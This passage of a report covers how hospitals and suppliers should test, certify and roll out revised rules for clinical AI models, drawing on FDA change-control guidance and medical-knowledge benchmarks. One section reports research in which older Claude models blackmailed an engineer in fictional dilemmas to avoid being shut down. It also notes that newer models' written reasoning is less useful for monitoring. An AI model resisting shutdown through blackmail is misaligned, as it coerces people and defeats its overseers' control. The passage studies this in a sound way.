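A 5% risk of error is tolerable for one revision, but the total risk grows with each further revision. If an AI proposes 20 bad rules and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Lanotte therefore limits the total risk over the life of the system. If the limit is 5%, the first revision may carry a 2.5% risk, the next 1.25%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%.

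Later revisions consequently need more evidence. With a single look and a 5-point margin, the first would need about 740 protected cases and each later one about 140 more, so the tenth would need about 2,000. (Dividing each allowance between the overall and protected rates raises these numbers further.)

Under this budget, Lanotte allows only one attempt for each version of the rule, so a proposal that never passes can block all later ones and leave an outdated rule in force indefinitely. A hospital could permit more attempts, but it would have to divide the version's allowance among them in advance.

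### What the simulations found

Lanotte tested the method on artificial data, with a 90% threshold. The proposer was a small statistical model trained on 4,000 artificial tasks. It had no access to the success rate of protected cases. In a separate check, the model ranked the candidate rules wrongly in 65 of 500 tasks.

In a simulation of repeated checking, an ordinary test applied after every case wrongly accepted a rule in 190 of 1,000 runs when the rule's true success rate was 89.9%, just below the threshold. Lanotte's bound never accepted that rule, but it needed a median of 1,461 cases to accept a good rule with a true rate of 98%. An exact test that also allowed for repeated checking needed 240.

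Other simulations compared certifying the overall rate alone with certifying both rates.

| Protected cases | Runs accepted on the overall rate alone | Runs accepted when both rates must pass |
|---|---|---|
| **1%, 3% or 5% of the total, always fail** | 600 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| **7% of the total, always fail** | 167 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| **20% of the total, succeed 80% or 88% of the time** | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
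| **20% of the total, succeed 92% of the time** | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| **20% of the total, succeed 95% or 99% of the time** | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The method is slow to accept rules that only narrowly meet the requirement. The rules in the 92% row met the 90% requirement, but the governor did not accept them before the simulation ended. By the paper's formula, proving a two-point margin takes about 30,000 protected cases.

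Lanotte also simulated 100 long histories in which the protected success rate fell in stages from 99% to 55%. When the governor used only the overall rate, it activated an average of 4.8 revisions per history, and in 27 histories it activated at least one while the protected rate was below 90%. When it required both rates to pass, it activated an average of 2.7 revisions per history and none while the protected rate was below 90%.

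The last experiment simulated 30,000 hospital alarms for low blood oxygen, about 10% of them critical. The AI proposed extending the response deadline from three time units to eight. Staff met the new deadline for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. The change passed a test of the overall rate after 3,321 alarms, but it never passed the test of both rates. The AI also proposed dropping the protected response, which the governor rejected without testing it on any cases.

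These results confirm that the method works as the proofs predict. They don't show how often real revisions fail protected cases, because Lanotte chose the failure rates.

### What a passed test does not cover

The statistical guarantee covers only the cases in the test. Two hospitals could have identical results throughout the test and different results the next day, for example if one loses half its laboratory staff. The test data cannot distinguish them. Applying the result to future patients assumes that conditions will stay the same, but entries become outdated because conditions change.

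Conditions can also change during the test. Suppose 98% of the first 500 cases succeed, but only 80% of the next 100. The average over all 600 cases is 95%, which is enough to certify a 90% rate, even though the current rate is well below 90%. The hospital should therefore look at the most recent cases separately and keep measuring both rates after activation.

The protected core may be wrong. Lanotte's governor enforces whatever core the designers supply and never revises it. If new research shows that patients with heart failure need the kidney test most, the governor will still give special protection only to those with kidney disease. The core is a frozen reference too, so it needs review dates and a separate procedure for changing it. If the assistant is a language model, it may not follow the new text even if the rule has been certified.

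### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Makers of AI medical devices want to keep improving them, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress created an optional alternative in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a maker doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* the FDA has already approved.

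In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
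- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, against the unmodified device.

One of the FDA's examples is software that highlights possible cancers in medical images. The plan lets the maker speed up the software as long as its *sensitivity* (the share of real cases it detects) and *specificity* (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. The maker can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new application. A version for a different dose of the imaging drug would need one, because the plan doesn't mention a change of dose.

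A listed change also falls outside the plan if it misses its pass mark or the maker departs from the agreed methods. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA staff said such a change will probably need a new application. Changes must also keep the device within its intended use. Altering the plan itself generally requires a new application too, so a maker can't use a plan to widen the plan's own limits.

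The law also guards against small changes adding up. Makers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. They must compare the new device with the version of the existing one that the FDA reviewed, not with a version that another maker has since changed under a plan.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. Makers that have a plan may not have used it.

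Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker has tested an updated version that also considers age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the update with the original on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the test plan did not require an improvement. It required the update to meet the same overall targets as the original (sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%) and to be no more than 10 points worse on either measure. The update met both requirements. The 10-point margin is generous, since a fall of that size in sensitivity would mean about eight more missed diagnoses among the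 83 patients with the disease.

The update would not have met Lanotte's condition of fresh cases, because the company had already tested the original on the same 300 patients. None of them was in the training data, but the company knew how the original had performed on them. If a company tries many updates on the same patients, one may pass by luck. The FDA's earlier guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommended test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. Independence from the training data does not by itself prevent a company from reusing test patients.

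In the Fibresolve results, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, which the average doesn't show. Both would have failed the 30% target if it had applied to this group separately. Comparing the update with the original can't reveal this weakness, because they share it. The numbers are small, but a non-invasive diagnosis could be especially useful in early disease.

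A hospital could write a similar plan for its own rules. For drug D, the plan might let the kidney-test deadline move between three and seven days, require new test cases for every revision, set a separate pass mark for patients with kidney disease, and send any dose change to the committee.

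## Getting the AI to follow the revised text

When the committee cuts the dose of drug D from two tablets to one, the hospital can edit the library in a minute, but the assistant may still recommend two. The model learned medicine from text written before the revision, and editing the library doesn't change its weights. The model receives the new entry only as a few lines of input, which it has to use in place of what it learned.

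A verifier with the new dose will block an answer of two tablets. But many recommendations have conditions and exceptions that are hard to turn into an exact rule, so the hospital also needs to know how well the model itself applies a revised text.

### What models retain of older medicine

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested models on medical questions whose answers had changed. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane's systematic reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had a language model turn each one into a question with a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information. This produced 16,501 question-verdict pairs. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and in 512 cases the verdict had changed. In 2011, for example, reviewers wanted larger trials before saying whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children.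 By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little.

Eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, answered the 512 questions from memory. They gave the outdated verdict 32.0% to 40.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three verdicts. Six of the models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, by at most 4.8 points on F1 (an accuracy score out of 100, averaged here over the three verdicts). The other two matched the new verdicts better, Llama 3.3 by 7.4 points. So the scores are stronger evidence that the models had not learned the new verdicts than that they were repeating the old ones.

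Some individual answers do rely on old findings. Mistral 24B, released in January 2025, said that probiotics protect very premature babies from a dangerous bowel disease, citing a 2014 Cochrane review. Cochrane's 2023 update had found the evidence too weak to guide practice.

Models probably favor older findings because people have had longer to repeat them. Vladika and colleagues found that the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of recent ones in the public training data of one model, OLMo 2. Average scores were also lower on more recent questions, and the decline began with questions dated years before the models' training data ended, so the cutoff date can't be the whole explanation. By the time a committee revises a dose, the web may hold a decade of articles and patient leaflets with the old one, and the next model will train on them too.

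### Three ways to deliver a revision

The hospital can *supply the new text with each question*, as an assistant with a reference library already does. Vladika and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding the abstract of the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to each of the 512 questions. F1 rose by 3.2 to 16.2 points in all five models, but the best score was only 42.2. The first search result may not have been the right paper, so a well-kept library should do better.

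*Retraining* changes the model's weights, but a few examples of the new dose may not outweigh everything the model read before. FineTuneBench, a 2024 test of commercial services that let customers train a model further, found that models learned revised knowledge, including changed medical guidelines, even less reliably than new facts. Retraining can also alter answers that nobody meant to change.

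*Editing stored facts* is more targeted. Researchers find the weights that contribute most to a particular answer and change them so that the model gives a different one. But the change may not carry over to answers that depend on the fact. If the dose of drug D is edited from two tablets a day to one, the model may state the new dose correctly but still calculate that a 30-day prescription needs 60 tablets. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of failure in 2023 using questions that each required several linked facts. In a separate test of such knock-on effects, Cohen and colleagues got better results by putting the new fact in the prompt. Both teams used models that are now old, and a hospital that rents its model can't edit the weights.

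| | When it takes effect | Main risk | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supply the text with each question** | At the next question | The model ignores or misapplies part of it | Restore the old entry |
| **Retrain the model** | After a training run and new tests | The old answer survives, or other answers change | Go back to the old model |
| **Edit stored facts** | After the edit and new tests | Related answers keep the old fact | Restore the old weights |

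For a medical library, supplying the model with the text is the best default. It is fast and reversible, and an investigator can see exactly what the model received. Retraining makes more sense for conduct documents, which have to influence behaviour even in situations where a search would not find the relevant passage.

### Asking for the rule of a particular year

A hospital sometimes needs the old rule as well, because whoever reviews a March prescription has to judge it by the March entry.

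*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this from memory. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a guideline. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time.

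Models did only 25% to 54% as well on questions about an earlier year's guideline as on questions about the current one. In another test, the researchers asked whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched its answers at the right year for only 3.6% of the revisions, and its answers for 78% of them followed no consistent pattern over time.

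Search tools helped GPT-5 unevenly. With one set of tools, its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 51.9% on dated questions and from 79.7% to 85.3% on current ones. With another, it rose by 5.9 points on dated questions but fell by 3.2 points on current ones. The small differences may mean little, because GPT-5 without tools scored nine points lower in the main comparison, which included reordered versions of each question.

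Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly. They attribute the error to conflicting results from a web search it had also run. A hospital should therefore move the old entry from the collection its assistant searches to the archive on the day the new one takes effect.

### Noticing a change and applying all of it

Even when a model has the right text and no distracting material, it can apply a revision incompletely. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes to single recommendations, taken from 308 pairs of successive guideline versions. GPT-5 extracted the changes and then checked them in a separate step. The changes include new recommendations, withdrawals, replacements, changed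 doses and changes in which patients a recommendation covers.

The researchers set up three conditions. In the *full-evidence* condition, the model received the old recommendation and the relevant passages from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. In the *prior-only* condition, it received only the old recommendation, and in the *closed-book* condition, only the topic. They compared 14 models in the full-evidence condition, which most resembles an assistant with an up-to-date library.

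GPT-5 then graded each answer on three points. Suppose the new entry reads "one tablet of drug D a day, or two for patients over 120 kg, with a kidney test after a month". An answer of "one tablet a day" *recognises* the revision because it moves in the right direction. It is *clinically correct* if it agrees with the new guidance. It doesn't *fully incorporate* the revision, because it leaves out the dose for heavier patients and the kidney test.

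| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| **Phi-4** | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| **MedGemma-27B (trained for medicine)** | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in the study and Llama-3.1-8B the weakest. Larger models generally did better, but the gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it barely narrowed as models in the same family got larger. Going from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 32-billion one raised full incorporation by 4.7 points and recognition by 3.2. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may well do better.

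Zeng and colleagues analysed Qwen3-4B, a small model, in most detail. When new guidance replaced old guidance on the same question, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. It fully incorporated 72.0% of withdrawn recommendations. There were only 73 replacements and 75 withdrawals, and the differences across all 12 types of change could be due to chance, so this ranking is not a sound basis for hospital policy.

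Qwen3-4B wrongly kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, which was a less common error than omission. The rate was 10.7% when the guideline had changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation, for example from "should" to "may", and 3.0% when the recommendation was new. Longer recommendations were also harder to incorporate in full. This is a good reason to split a long entry into several short ones, though the study didn't test whether splitting helps.

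When told to put the new evidence first, Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 4.3% of answers instead of 5.9%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation went from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could easily be chance. The instruction is easy to add and worth using, but an answer that drops the old dose can still leave out the kidney test.

### How far to trust the grader

Two doctors checked 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 277 recognised the revision, 156 fully incorporated it and 238 were clinically correct. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 (42%) were clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out but were consistent with the new guidance.

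GPT-5 agreed with the doctors on full incorporation for 85.3% of the answers. The published percentages imply that it passed 30 of the 144 answers the doctors found incomplete and failed 14 of the 156 they found complete. A second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, found almost the same gap between recognition and full incorporation in Qwen3-4B's answers (31.4 points against 32.3). But both graders come from OpenAI, and GPT-5 wrote the reference answers, so the graders could share mistakes that comparing them would not reveal. The doctors, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, judged recommendations from many specialties other than their own.

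The task may have lowered the scores. The prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which encourages a model to leave out conditions, and Qwen3-4B ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. An assistant that has to state every condition might do better. The gap is too large and consistent across models to dismiss, but the exact rates will depend on the instructions.

### When the revised text is a conduct document

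A developer that revises its conduct document can put the new clause in the model's instructions as a stopgap. To change the model's behaviour more deeply, the developer has to train the model on the new text and hope the training carries over to situations it didn't include.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mainly on older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But this kind of direct training did not improve results on separate automated audits for other kinds of misconduct. A developer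 that tested only with dilemmas like those in the training data would therefore have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved.

Training on a different dataset generalised much better. In it, a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Anthropic's constitution. This dataset had about a tenth as much text as the first, yet it cut misbehaviour on the original tests to about zero and improved the audit results too. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

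They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than the same information written as questions and answers. According to Anthropic, *Model Spec Midtraining*, published the same month, similarly found that models generalise better from alignment training if they are first taught to understand their specification.

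Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw narrow effects from the most direct training and say that their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

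None of these experiments replaced an old clause with a contradictory new one, so they do not show how often a model would keep following the old clause. A model trained before OpenAI's October revision, for example, might correctly describe the new rule on side effects and still refuse to let a user override it. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in Claude, whose answers differed depending on whether they asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Testers should put the model in situations where the old and new clauses require different actions, including situations unlike those in the training data.

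They also can't rely on the model's written reasoning to see which clause it applied. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Testing a release of 1,000 changes

Suppose a supplier maintains a library of 10,000 entries for a group of hospitals, and one release changes 1,000 of those entries. Committees have already approved the revised entries, and the supplier now has to find out whether the assistant follows them.

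*Every changed entry needs its own test*, because testing only a sample wouldn't show whether the AI follows the other entries. The tester lists each part of the new entry, such as the dose, the patients it covers and the follow-up test, and for each part writes a question about a patient for whom it matters. A short program can check numbers in the answers, but a model has to grade the rest.

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, the assistant would recognise 980 of the 1,000 changes and give 916 clinically correct answers, and the grader would pass 779 as complete. With Qwen3-4B the grader would pass only 585. The grader also makes mistakes. If it makes them at the same rates as in the doctors' sample, 779 passes would correspond to about 813 answers that are really complete:

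| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete answers** | 740 | 73 | 813 |
| **Incomplete answers** | 39 | 148 | 187 |
| **Total** | 779 | 221 | 1,000 |

Pharmacists would have to look at 221 failures, a third of which are false alarms. They can fix some of the others by splitting the entry or rewording it without changing its meaning. For entries that still fail, the supplier can limit the assistant to selecting the entry and use a program to print the approved text word for word. The assistant can still select the wrong entry, but it can't leave the kidney test out of the right one.

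The grader would pass about 39 incomplete answers. If 42% of them are clinically wrong, as in the doctors' sample, roughly 17 wrong answers would reach patients. A spot check of 100 of the 779 answers that passed should find about five incomplete ones.

*The tester must check separately that the AI no longer gives the old answer.* At Qwen3-4B's rate, 59 of the 1,000 answers would keep outdated content, or 43 with the instruction to put new evidence first. The tester should try to elicit the old advice with questions that assume it, such as "My patient takes two tablets of drug D a day. When is the second one due?" Questions that depend on the changed fact, such as how many tablets to dispense for a month, can reveal an old dose that a direct question misses.

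*The 9,000 unchanged entries need retesting too*, especially after retraining. It makes more sense to test all of them than a sample, since the questions already exist and a computer can ask them. If the supplier tested a random 300 and found none had got worse, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the entries had, but that could still be about 90 entries. Models often word answers differently from one run to the next, so the supplier should first run the old version twice. If 90 answers differ in substance between those two runs, 100 differences with the new version would be unremarkable, but 300 would need an explanation.

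### Releasing in stages and going back

The supplier can catch some of the remaining 17 errors by releasing the new version to a few patients first. Suppose the hospitals ask 4,000 questions a day that involve changed entries, spread evenly over all 1,000 entries. If a wrong entry always produces a wrong answer, a full release would give 68 wrong answers a day. A first stage with 5% of the questions would give 200 answers a day, three or four of them wrong, and one pharmacist could check all 200 before they reach patients.

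After two weeks at that rate, each changed entry would have come up 2.8 times on average. The chance that an entry had not come up at all is e^(−2.8), or about 6%, so the pharmacist would have seen all but about one of the 17 wrong entries. Real questions are much less evenly spread. An entry on a rare disease might not come up for a year, so the supplier has to rely on invented cases for such entries.

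The supplier should stage changes by hospital or ward instead of by question. Otherwise the same patient could get the old dose on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. Staging also delays good changes, and an urgent safety warning shouldn't wait two weeks. The supplier can suspend the old entry everywhere at once and introduce its replacement in stages.

*The previous version has to stay ready for use*, and the supplier should decide in advance when to return to it. One dangerous answer is enough to suspend an entry, while a rise in errors across many entries is a reason to withdraw the whole release. The previous version includes the library, the model, its instructions and the verifier, and these have to change together. If the supplier restored the old library but left the new verifier running, the verifier would reject every answer that followed a restored entry. A supplier that rents its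 model also needs a contract that keeps the old model available.

Returning to the old version also restores the entries that the committees found to be wrong. When the supplier prepares the release, it should mark which of these entries are dangerous, so that patients affected by them go to a pharmacist after a return.

Each answer needs a record of the entries it used and their versions, along with the versions of the model, the instructions and the verifier, identified by file hashes where possible. With this record, the supplier can find every patient who received an answer based on a faulty entry. Without it, an investigator would have to reconstruct the rules from backups, as the team in Boston did with its lead-test reminder, or ask a model what the guidance was at the time.
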